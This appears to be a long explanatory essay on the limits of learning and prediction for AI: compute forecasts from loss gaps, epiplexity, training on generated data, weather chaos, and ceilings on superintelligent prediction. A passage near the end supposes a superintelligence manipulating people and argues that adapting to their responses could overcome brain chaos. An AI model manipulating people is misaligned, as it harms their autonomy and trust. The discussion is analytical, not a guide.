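### From the gap to a training budget

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI use the gap between a model's loss and the entropy of text without equating that entropy with human ability. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), which sets out a method known as the Direct Approach, they ask how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. They argue that if a model can write text as long as a scientific paper without the judge detecting it, the model must be at least as competent as the people who write such papers.

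The gap L − E is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, which is also the average evidence that each token gives a perfect judge. The judge starts at even odds and stops at a chosen confidence γ. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, which is ln 9 or 2.2 nats of evidence. The judge is right nine times in ten and wrong once, so the average evidence in the right direction is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76 nats. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the expected number of tokens. Human judges miss most of the clues, so the method multiplies the result by a slowdown factor s. For two equally likely sources,

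k ≈ s × (2γ − 1) ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / (L − E)

Under the original Chinchilla formula, the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the entropy of text is 0.25 nats per token, and a perfect judge would need about 7 tokens to tell the model's text from human text. A person who needs 50 times as much text would need about 360 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

The calculation can also be reversed to estimate a training budget, going from a required length to a gap and then to compute. Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch's staff to estimate the two unknowns, the slowdown and the length at which a model becomes transformative. The central 70% of their distribution runs from about 10 to 290 for the slowdown and from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is a slowdown of 53 and a length of 21,000 tokens, and with those values the model must come within 0.0045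 nats of the floor. That takes about 10³⁵ FLOP by the original Chinchilla formula, which is close to Cotra's estimate for a brain-sized network with a medium horizon. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett wrote that this kind of reasoning suggested a hard upper bound of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the algorithms of 2022, with a central estimate between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵.

The method gives an upper bound because a model can be competent without resembling a person. For example, a strong Go program makes moves that no human would. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* presents the bound as a limit on how hard it is to train a competent model, not as a prediction of how developers will train one. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls the result a conditional forecast of an upper bound, because it holds only if the scaling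 laws continue and the other assumptions are right.

The assumption that a perfect imitation of an expert would be as useful as the expert seems reasonable for work that consists of writing, but it is less clear for work that depends on experiments or on knowledge the text leaves out. The calculation also treats the slowdown as constant, although judges may get better or worse as the remaining differences become subtler. Strictly speaking, the gap, KL(p‖q), measures how fast evidence accumulates in human text that a human wrote it. The loss does not measure the corresponding rate for the model's text, KL(q‖p), which is slightly different.

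The floor, E, is a bigger problem than any of these. Replacing the original Chinchilla formula with the 2024 refit alone lowers the central figure from about 10³⁵ to 3 × 10³² FLOP, a factor of about 400. The required gap of 0.0045 nats is about a seventh of the refit's standard error for E, so nobody could tell from the loss whether a model had reached it. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They intended it to measure the slowdown, but it would also show how much text judges need for each model, without any estimate of the entropy.

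## Whether computation can add usable information

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became stronger than any human at chess without reading a text or seeing a human game. It started from the rules, which Finzi and colleagues estimate would fit into a few hundred bytes, and a training procedure that can be written as a short program. After training, its neural network had tens of millions of parameters, holding megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of positions. By Kolmogorov's measure, the network contains hardly more information than the rules and the training program, because running that program reproduces it. The random choices in training can come from a pseudorandom generator, so they add only a short key. By Shannon's measure, the network contains no information, and neither do the digits of π.

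A network with random parameters takes up as much space as AlphaZero's and plays terribly, so file size doesn't measure what AlphaZero gained. A short program could play perfectly by trying every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then picking the move with the best guaranteed result. But its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so it would take far too long on any real computer. AlphaZero's skill contains almost no information by Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures, because they put no limit on how long an observer can compute.

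### Information for an observer who can't compute everything

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, dropped that assumption. They fix a set V of predictors that the observer is able to run, and ask how well the best of them predicts Y, with and without seeing X:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

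Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to y after seeing x. The second quantity, the predictive V-information, equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible function.

Suppose an intercepted, encrypted message reports whether a fleet will sail, and both answers are equally likely. In Shannon's terms the message carries 1 bit about the fleet, as much as the plain text does, because unlimited computation would break the code. For readers who can't break it, the encrypted message carries no usable information. Decrypting it raises the V-information from 0 to 1 bit, whereas by the data processing inequality no processing can increase Shannon information. V-information can also be larger in one direction than the other, as in the earlier example of two large primes and their product.

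V-information is practical because researchers can estimate it by training one model with X and another without it, then subtracting the losses. Finzi and colleagues see two drawbacks. The set V limits which predictors an observer can run, but not the time it takes to find a good one. V-information also measures only the uncertainty that remains, while for AlphaZero one would like to know how much the network has learned.

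### Structure and noise

Finzi and colleagues' own measure starts from a message in two parts. The sender first transmits a program P that gives a probability to every possible dataset, and then the data themselves, in a code based on those probabilities. A longer program may shorten the second part. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that makes the whole message shortest on average:

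P* minimises |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[−log₂ P*(X)]

|P| is the program's length in bits. S_T is the epiplexity, the structure that this observer can find in the data, and H_T is the time-bounded entropy, everything that still looks random.

A million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time would take a million bits to encode without a model. A program of perhaps 100 bits can specify the bias, which reduces the encoding of the tosses to about 469,000 bits. The data therefore have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Data with high epiplexity need a long program that shortens the rest of the message by more than the program's own length.

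Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information each one absorbed. Their simpler estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If a network's loss averages 3.5 bits per token over a billion tokens and ends at 3.2, it has absorbed about 300 million bits. A more rigorous method trains a student network on text from a teacher network and adds up the divergence between them at every step. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than the amounts. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that both methods take too much computation to provide a signal for training a network directly.

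### A million random-looking bits from a short key

A pseudorandom generator G turns a random key of k bits into a string of n bits that no feasible test can tell from random. The Shannon entropy of the output is still k. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer whose computing time grows no faster than some power of n,

H(G(key)) − H(key) > n − k − nε(k) − c

where H is the time-bounded entropy, c is a constant and ε(k) is the largest advantage that any feasible test has, which is negligible for a good generator. A key of 256 bits could in this way become a million bits of apparent randomness.

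To see why, suppose a fast model predicted these strings noticeably better than chance. It would give many of them a probability of at least 2ᵗ/2ⁿ, which is 2ᵗ times the probability under pure guessing. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most one in 2ᵗ of all strings can have a probability that high. Checking a string's probability would then be a feasible test for telling the generator's output from random strings, but by definition no such test exists. The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved, although modern cryptography depends on it.

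The generator's output has almost no epiplexity, so what it adds is useless to a learner. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the epiplexity of some data grows with the data's length n, but they guarantee only logarithmic growth, and the proof doesn't identify an example. The theorems therefore establish that computation can create apparent randomness, but the claim that it creates large amounts of learnable structure depends on experiments.

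They prove that if a short, fast program can undo a transformation, the transformation can raise the total of S and H by at most about the length of that program, provided the observer gets the extra time to run it. Converting a file to another format therefore adds almost nothing, and processes that are hard to reverse are a better choice for generating informative data.

### Three rules for a row of cells

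The clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues ran a rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained networks to predict the final row from the first. For each rule, they estimated the information in a dataset of 100 million tokens.

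| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic and easy to reverse | Soon reaches its best value | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | Makes no progress | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex patterns that are partly predictable | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out and the row has only moved 48 places, which a network learns quickly. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can keep improving by learning more of them. All three rules are equally short and run for the same number of steps, so neither the length of a program nor its running time determines how much a learner can get from its output.

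An ordinary program needs only 3,072 cell updates to compute any of these final rows exactly. The networks could not predict rule 30 here, probably because they had at most nine layers, too few to work through 48 steps in order. A second experiment supports this explanation. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps and had some networks write out the row after every four steps before giving the final answer. With little training compute, these networks did worse than the ones that answered directly. Past a certain amount, they suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped, most likely because they had learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. Epiplexity therefore depends on both the data and the learner. Finzi and colleagues expect that more compute will usually reveal more structure in natural data.

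*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated market crashes. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated prices if it has to work out how they are generated, but the epiplexity of those prices can collapse once the model has the simulator's code.

### The same chess games in two orders

By Shannon's measure, a dataset holds the same information whatever order it is read in. Finzi and colleagues tested this with chess games from Lichess, training networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on up to about 5 billion characters. They arranged the data in two ways, with each game's final position either after its moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but inferring the moves from the position takes much more understanding of the board. With enough compute, the position-first data had higher loss and higher epiplexity.

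They then gave a network of each kind 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the position-first network was clearly more accurate at judging which side stands better and by how much. This suggests that the harder order had taught it something reusable. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the judging task also presents a position first, so it looks more like the position-first training data. However, the puzzles consist of moves, which should have favoured the other network, and it gained no advantage.

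The result is also due more to the networks than to chess. A general program could rearrange the text before scoring it, so by the restriction on reversible transformations, the two versions must have nearly the same total information for such a program. A network that reads from left to right can't rearrange the text, so the order matters.

Another of their experiments shows that a predictor can learn methods that are absent from the program that generated its data. The program drew a random table of the probabilities with which each of eight symbols follows another, then used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The network was given the sequence and the table with some entries missing. It learned to look up the entries it had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The program contained no method of estimation because it always had the whole table. Epiplexity was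 highest when part of the table was missing, because the network then needed both skills, and lower when the table was complete or entirely missing.

### Text, images and transfer

Language models trained on text are useful for tasks as far from writing as controlling robots, while models trained on images rarely transfer so widely. Finzi and colleagues propose that text contains more structure to learn. With 5 billion tokens of each type of data and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of compute, web text had the most epiplexity, their measure of this structure, followed by chess games and then small greyscale pictures. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

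For larger datasets they derive epiplexity from scaling laws. If the loss falls with the number of training tokens D as B/D^β, and the dataset has N tokens, then with unlimited compute

S = β/(1 − β) × B × N^(1−β)

in nats. The original Chinchilla fit gives 9 × 10¹⁰ bits for a trillion tokens of text, or some 3% of the total information, and the 2024 refit gives about a fifth less. For a trillion tokens of 32-by-32 images, the constants that Finzi and colleagues use give about 5 × 10⁹ bits.

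These figures are consistent with the proposed explanation but do not test it. Text differs from pictures in many other ways, including that people write about nearly every task they perform. Epiplexity measures how much structure a dataset contains, not what that structure is about, so a dataset could be rich in structure that is useless for the task at hand, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite an earlier experiment in which Jiang and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters, favouring whichever kinds of text were lowering the loss fastest. Those models did better on seven tasks than models trained on the usual mixture, and they had also learned more structure as measured by epiplexity. But this is a single comparison, and the better results might have another cause.

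### Training on generated data

If computation can add usable information, models should be able to learn from text that other models wrote. The best-known evidence against this is model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). When each model learns mainly from its predecessor's output, rare patterns appear too seldom in the samples for the next model to learn them, and errors compound. The coin model described earlier loses most of its variety for the same reason.

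Suppose that model kept its old tosses instead of discarding them, added 100 new ones each round and learned from all of them. The tosses added in round 99 would make up only a hundredth of the total, so they could hardly shift the estimate. On average, about 99.4% of the variety would survive, however many rounds followed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), where collapse no longer occurred once generated data were added to the real data instead of replacing them. In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, Gwern considers the collapse results irrelevant to real training because no developer discards all the real data.

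Even when a model avoids collapse, training on accumulated real and generated data can leave it worse than a model trained on the real data alone, according to a finding by Kazdan and colleagues cited in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* makes a stronger claim, that collapse persists in large models and occurs even with small shares of generated data. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for an error that grows without limit, and they list at least three other things that people call collapse, such as a model that ends up producing only a few kinds of output. A small share of generated text could therefore do some lasting damage without making the error grow without limit. In either case, there is no reason to expect a model to improve by imitating unfiltered generated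 text.

The successes involve some kind of selection. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) collects examples in which a program checks the model's output. AlphaGeometry-style systems, which learn from generated geometry problems, reached the level of olympiad gold medallists. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produced the large reasoning gains of 2025. FunSearch, LegoNE and AlphaEvolve discovered algorithms with certified guarantees, some better than the best human designs. Where no exact check exists, a fixed judge can help. In 2026 Anthropic reported large gains on long tasks from separating the model that does the work from the one that evaluates it.

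The judge has to stay fixed. Li and colleagues trained a judge that had to infer what users wanted, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. It rejected more answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed.

They explain the pattern by adding a term to the data processing inequality. With W for the world, D for the data, M for the model and F for outside feedback,

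I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D) + I(W; F | D)

The last term is the information that feedback adds about the world beyond what is in the data. It is zero when a model learns only from itself and positive when, for example, a person picks the best of 1,024 answers. That choice adds at most 10 bits.

This works well for human ratings and laboratory results, but poorly for Li and colleagues' most impressive examples. A proof checker is a short program, and its verdict on any proof follows from its rules. If the training data already include those rules, the verdicts contain no further Shannon information, and the last term is zero. The model still improves, because it could not have worked out the verdicts in the time available. Gwern's example is a language model that learns from games played by Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The games contain nothing that the rules don't already imply, so the model is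 learning the results of computation that Stockfish has already done. Similarly, a model that writes many answers, keeps the best and trains on it can learn to do in one attempt what previously took many.

### Where the defenders of the inequality are right

A post on the lydianottingham blog defends the data processing inequality, arguing that V-information gets its extra bits from an unacknowledged source, the choice of processing function. Pimentel and Cotterell offered a counterexample to the inequality in which subtracting the true average from a set of measurements makes the data more useful. But only an observer who already knew the true average could do that subtraction. Similarly, when a language model turns sentences into features that make other tasks easier, the features draw on all the text the model learned from, so a fair account has to include that text.

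Nottingham extends the argument to decryption, reasoning that an observer who tries every key must know the language to recognise the right message among the gibberish. This is true of many ciphers but not of Xu and colleagues' example, which uses RSA encryption with a known public key. The public key determines the private one, so anyone who can factor the number in the public key can decrypt the message. A few lines of code can do this given enough time, so the observer lacks only computation.

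The argument also has a numerical limit, because choosing a function that takes m bits to describe can bring in at most m bits about the world. That could account for a great deal when the function is a language model with billions of parameters, but it can't account for AlphaZero, whose rules and training program are thousands of times smaller than what its network holds. Nottingham was answering Xu and colleagues, not the later work on epiplexity, and expressed high uncertainty about the argument.

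Neither side disputes the theorem. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains that processing can create new information, but not information about an earlier message. Xu and colleagues' definitions lead to a statement that both sides can accept. Unlimited predictors include all the limited ones, so they do at least as well:

H_V(W | D) ≥ H(W | D)

The left side is a limited observer's uncertainty about the world after seeing the data, and the right side is the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited computation. Computation can reduce the observer's uncertainty to the right side but no further. For the best move in a chess position, the right side is zero, so computation can supply the whole answer. For the result of a fair coin toss that nobody has seen, both sides are 1 bit, so computation can't help.

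### What the data leave open

Most practical questions lie between chess and the coin. The laws of physics and a drug's structure imply a lot about how it acts in the body, and models could learn much of this from simulations, but not which patients will forget to take it. The argument that AI will stall when developers run out of text holds for facts that can't be derived from what is already known, unless someone collects new data. It gives no reason to expect a stall in mathematics or in much of programming, where the rules settle the answers. Nobody has measured the two sides of the inequality for the things people want from AI in general.

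In particle physics, computation makes available predictions that the theory already implies. According to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026), physicists can't write down a formula for what their theories predict a detector will record, so they simulate it. One collision takes 1 to 10 seconds to simulate in full, and a thorough analysis may need one to ten billion of them, which would take a single processor about 30 to 3,000 years. Neural networks that learn from such simulations can produce similar data 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

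The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and its electronics have microseconds to select which ones to keep. No later analysis can recover what the detector failed to record. A simulation can't replace those records either, because it contains only the physics its designers put in. If they left out a particle or described the detector wrongly, the simulated data will repeat the mistake, and so will any network trained on them. Physicists have to compare the simulation with real collisions to find the mistake.

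## How much of the world can be predicted at all

Weather forecasters have much the same problem as physicists at a collider. The present state of the atmosphere may well determine next month's weather, but nobody can measure that state exactly, and no amount of computation can recover the missing detail. How far ahead they can forecast depends on how quickly small errors in the measurements grow.

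### What a better measurement buys

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement of the starting state is off by ε, the forecast is off by about ε·e^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the rate at which errors grow (the Lyapunov exponent). The forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some size Δ, such as the typical difference between two random days in the same season. Setting ε·e^(λt) equal to Δ gives the prediction horizon:

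T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. If today's measurements are off by 1% of Δ, the forecast lasts about 13 days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would add ln 1,000 / 0.35, or about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. Each extra bit of precision halves the measurement error and adds two days to the forecast.

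*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives the example of an object whose position x, in metres, starts at 0.5 and changes once a second to x² − 1.9. If the starting position is wrong by one ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. With a measurement a million times as precise, it fails after 74 seconds. Even a measurement accurate to the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, would make the forecast last only about three times as long as the first.

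### Why the weather may have a fixed limit

By this formula, the horizon keeps growing as long as measurements improve. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than the formula implies, because small errors grow faster than large ones. An error in the position of one cloud can double within about an hour, while one in the position of a storm system takes days to double.

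In a simplified model of turbulence, an error takes a time proportional to L^(2/3) to spread from eddies of size L/2 to eddies of size L. If the last step, to the largest weather patterns, takes a time τ, the step before it takes 0.63τ, the one before that 0.40τ, and so on. The total is finite even if the error starts out infinitely small:

T = τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …) ≈ 2.7τ

If τ is five days, the limit is 13.5 days. A forecaster who already measured everything larger than 10 kilometres could extend the forecast by only about three hours by measuring everything smaller perfectly. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real atmosphere follows this pattern only below about 400 kilometres.

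Detailed simulations support the same general picture. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes three stages. Tiny differences between two simulations first grow inside storm clouds, and after 6 to 12 hours the clouds are completely different. Gravity waves then spread the differences, which finally grow into the large-scale circulation. Lorenz's 1969 model is a weaker basis for an exact figure because, as he later acknowledged, it left out some of the processes that drive and damp real weather. More realistic models put the prediction limit at about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

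Today's forecasts have not reached this limit. According to Selz and Craig, the butterfly effect takes over only when the uncertainty in the starting state falls to about a tenth of its present level. Until then, better measurements should extend forecasts at the rate the simple formula gives.

### Tests with machine-learning weather models

Machine-learning models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and they now forecast as well as the best physics-based models with a tiny fraction of the computing power. This also makes it easier to run experiments on how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) started the model Pangu-Weather from five states that differed by only a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. They did the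 same with ICON, a physics-based model with a grid fine enough to simulate storm clouds. After three days, the spread among Pangu's forecasts, measured by the variance of the winds, was about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. Pangu's errors grew at nearly the same slow rate however small they were at the start. If errors in the real atmosphere grew this way, more precise measurements could keep extending forecasts with no fixed limit.

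Selz and Craig's 2026 paper extended the test to six machine-learning models, with starting errors from today's level down to a thousandth of it. ICON, this time on a coarser grid, levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Some of the machine-learning models showed no limit. The rest seemed to have one, in the clearest cases at 15 to 17 days, but it came from numerical noise. In two models, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that four models that produce a range of possible forecasts are also poor at reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors.

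Most meteorologists would regard this as a defect of the models. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) suggest that the atmosphere may be more predictable than physics-based models imply. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared forecasts from GraphCast, another machine-learning model, with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. They reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a subset of 61 cases, with longer and more precise adjustment, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. They argue that if Lorenz's limit were real, no starting state should produce a useful forecast of the actual weather that far ahead.

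But the adjustments used the later weather that the forecasts were meant to predict. A starting state consists of millions of numbers, so the adjustments could have encoded a lot of information about the following month. The adjusted states also reduced the error at four days by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, against 62% in GraphCast, so some of the improvement must come from cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes.

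Vonich and Hakim's next experiment strengthens this objection. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the model instead, again using knowledge of the later weather.

| What they adjusted | Reduction in GraphCast's error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state | 79% |
| Model | 76% |
| Both | 80% |

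Changing only 1,536 numbers, about 0.004% of the model's parameters, reduced the day-ten error by 71%. A good fit in hindsight therefore doesn't show that better measurements would have produced a good forecast. When Vonich and Hakim accepted changes to the starting state only if they also helped Pangu-Weather, the state's contribution in GraphCast fell to 31% on a related measure, while in Pangu-Weather it rose from 14% to 21%. Changes that help both models are more likely to be real corrections, although the models may share some errors.

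In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that the models forecast so well yet lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast processes such as individual clouds. The models learn the average effect of those processes on large weather patterns without simulating them, and so avoid the rapid errors they cause. The official versions of Pangu-Weather fit this explanation. The version that advances 24 hours at a time has no butterfly effect and stays skilful for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time shows rapid error growth and stays skilful for only 2.0 days. However, the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up and may explain part of the difference. In a much simpler artificial system, where Hassanzadeh and colleagues could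 control the training data exactly, models trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth and forecast the large patterns about seven times less accurately.

A model that lacks the butterfly effect can't be good evidence that the atmosphere lacks it. The case for a limit of two to three weeks is still stronger, and nobody has yet made skilful day-by-day forecasts a month ahead without already knowing the outcome. This history also gives reason for caution about claimed limits on learning. An earlier estimate was that forecasting weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, assuming the forecaster searched them for a close match to today's weather. Neural networks instead learn patterns that apply in many places, and they have worked with about 40 years of records.

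### Fano's inequality and where people go

For human behaviour nobody has equations like those of the atmosphere, but entropy still limits how often a guess can be right. Suppose a predictor picks one of N possible outcomes and is right with probability Π. To tell someone the true outcome after the guess, it is enough to state whether the guess was right and, if not, which of the other N − 1 outcomes occurred. The first part takes h(Π) bits on average, where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, and the second at most log₂(N − 1) bits whenever the guess is wrong. The entropy H can't exceed the total:

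H ≤ h(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

This is Fano's inequality. Given H and N, it sets a maximum for Π that holds for every possible method.

Song, Qu, Blumm and Barabási (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, applied it to three months of records from 50,000 mobile-phone users. The records show which phone mast handled each call, and so roughly where the user was from hour to hour. A typical user who moved at random among the usual places would have an entropy of about 6 bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely locations. From the order in which users actually visited places, Song and colleagues estimated an entropy of only 0.8 bits. At Π = 0.93 and N = 64, the right-hand side is

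0.37 + 0.07 × 5.98 ≈ 0.8

so the best possible predictor would be right about 93% of the time. The maximum varied little from one person to another, even between people who stayed close to home and people who travelled widely.

This figure depends heavily on how the data divide up time and space. If someone stays ten hours at each place and then moves to one of four others at random, guessing "the same place as before" is right 90% of the time with hourly records and 98% of the time with records every ten minutes, though the person is no easier to predict. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2017) made this criticism in *An Alternative Approach to the Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, using location data from 604 people in Copenhagen. When they asked where a person would go next, rather than where the person would be in the next time slot, the maximum possible accuracy fell to 71%. Using larger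 areas also raises the figure, since the country most people will be in tomorrow can be predicted with near certainty.

The limit also applies only to a predictor who sees the same records. For someone who can also see a user's calendar, the entropy is lower, so they could be right more often. The inequality holds for every method, but the 93% is less certain because it depends on an entropy estimated from a finite sequence.

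### Life outcomes and world events

*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a large experiment that tested how well many people could predict with the same data. The data came from the Fragile Families study, which had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables about the families, covering the years up to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes they had not seen.

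The best predictions accounted for about 20% of the variation in hardship and grades, and only about 5% for the other four outcomes. At 20%, the typical error is just 11% smaller than from predicting the average for everyone. If grades follow a bell curve, that is about 0.16 bits of information per child. Complicated machine-learning methods did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables that experts chose.

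The result shows what those teams could do with those data, but it does not measure the entropy of the children's outcomes. About two thousand examples are few for finding patterns among 13,000 variables, and surveys miss a lot. For a follow-up paper, *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They attribute the errors partly to events after the last survey and circumstances it did not record, which no method could have recovered from the data, and partly to the small number of examples. Data on more families would help only with the errors caused by the small number of examples.

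Forecasting world events is another test, and it allows machines to be compared directly with people. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores each probability by the square of its distance from the outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. Models had already overtaken the general public. The institute extrapolated that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, so the gap has probably narrowed further or closed. But nobody knows the best achievable score on such questions, so even if models matched superforecasters, we wouldn't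 know how much better forecasts could get.

### The argument that some tasks have low ceilings

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, uses chaos to argue that there are tasks at which no intelligence could be very good. The argument applies even to a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, as long as it obeys the laws of physics. Every instrument has finite precision, and quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. In a chaotic system that uncertainty grows until it affects things people can see, and no reasoning can predict what happens after that.

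A superintelligence could often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, as climate scientists predict the average rainfall of a future decade but not the rain on a given day. It might also find patterns that people have missed. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves change chaotically, so even they can't be predicted.

The human brain is the most important case for Heninger and Johnson. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. If the whole brain amplifies atomic uncertainty into decisions, a superintelligence could not reliably predict how a person will respond, which would make people harder to manipulate. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, but they acknowledge that the extent of chaos in the whole brain is unsettled. Their argument is therefore conjectural for people, though it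 is strong for the weather.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. Part of its evidence is a test in which the chess engine Stockfish analysed 100 positions at different depths. Once a search had covered about half a million positions, each further doubling changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. This shows diminishing returns from searching deeper with one program. It doesn't show a limit on how well chess can be played, since AlphaZero beat Stockfish heavily by evaluating positions better.

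### Why a limit on prediction leaves room above people

The AI researcher Kaj Sotala had already answered an earlier version of the low-ceiling argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He accepts that the limits on prediction are real, and that looking further ahead often requires exponentially more measurements. But this doesn't imply that people are anywhere near the limits. A person looking at the sky might predict the weather a day or so ahead, while a computer model can predict it more than a week ahead. The ceiling on weather prediction, which is Heninger and Johnson's standard case, is therefore far above what an unaided mind can do.

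Sotala also notes that weather forecasters and chess masters develop real expertise, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists mostly don't. He explains the difference by the feedback they get. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while parole officers may wait years to find out and see few comparable cases. People may therefore do poorly at such jobs because they lack practice with feedback, not because the outcomes are inherently hard to predict. If so, a machine that learned from millions of cases could do much better, though the Fragile Families results suggest that it might not for some questions.

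A small advantage in prediction can also matter a great deal in competition. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* itself points out that a machine that could predict share prices five seconds ahead of its rivals could dominate trading. It also estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games.

More importantly, an agent rarely has to predict the distant future in one go, because it can measure again and correct its course. Consider balancing a weight on top of a light stick one metre long. Any lean grows about 23-fold every second, so to predict the stick's position a minute ahead, one would have to measure its starting angle about 10⁸¹ times more finely than the answer. Yet people can balance such a stick for minutes by watching it and moving their hand. Control engineers have proved that the least information needed to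 keep an unstable system in check is

λ / ln 2 bits per unit of time

for each direction in which errors grow. For the stick this is about 4.5 bits per second, less than half of the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister measured in human behaviour. Better prediction would hardly help here. What matters is how quickly and strongly the person can respond.

Chaos in the brain may protect people from manipulation less than one might hope, because a manipulator can adjust to their responses. A salesman can't predict a whole conversation, but he can listen to each answer before choosing his next sentence. Chaos would still hinder a plan that depended on what one person did years later, without any contact in between.

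Agents can also choose what to predict and what to rely on. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a weather model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere and to ignore details that nobody can predict weeks ahead. It performed about as well as the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts, and better on several measures in weeks five and six. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) reports comparable skill for a model that learned from more than 10,000 years of simulated weather. Engineers go further and build things that behave predictably. An airliner usually lands close to schedule, even though nobody can forecast the gusts it will meet, because its designers gave it enough power and control to cope with them.

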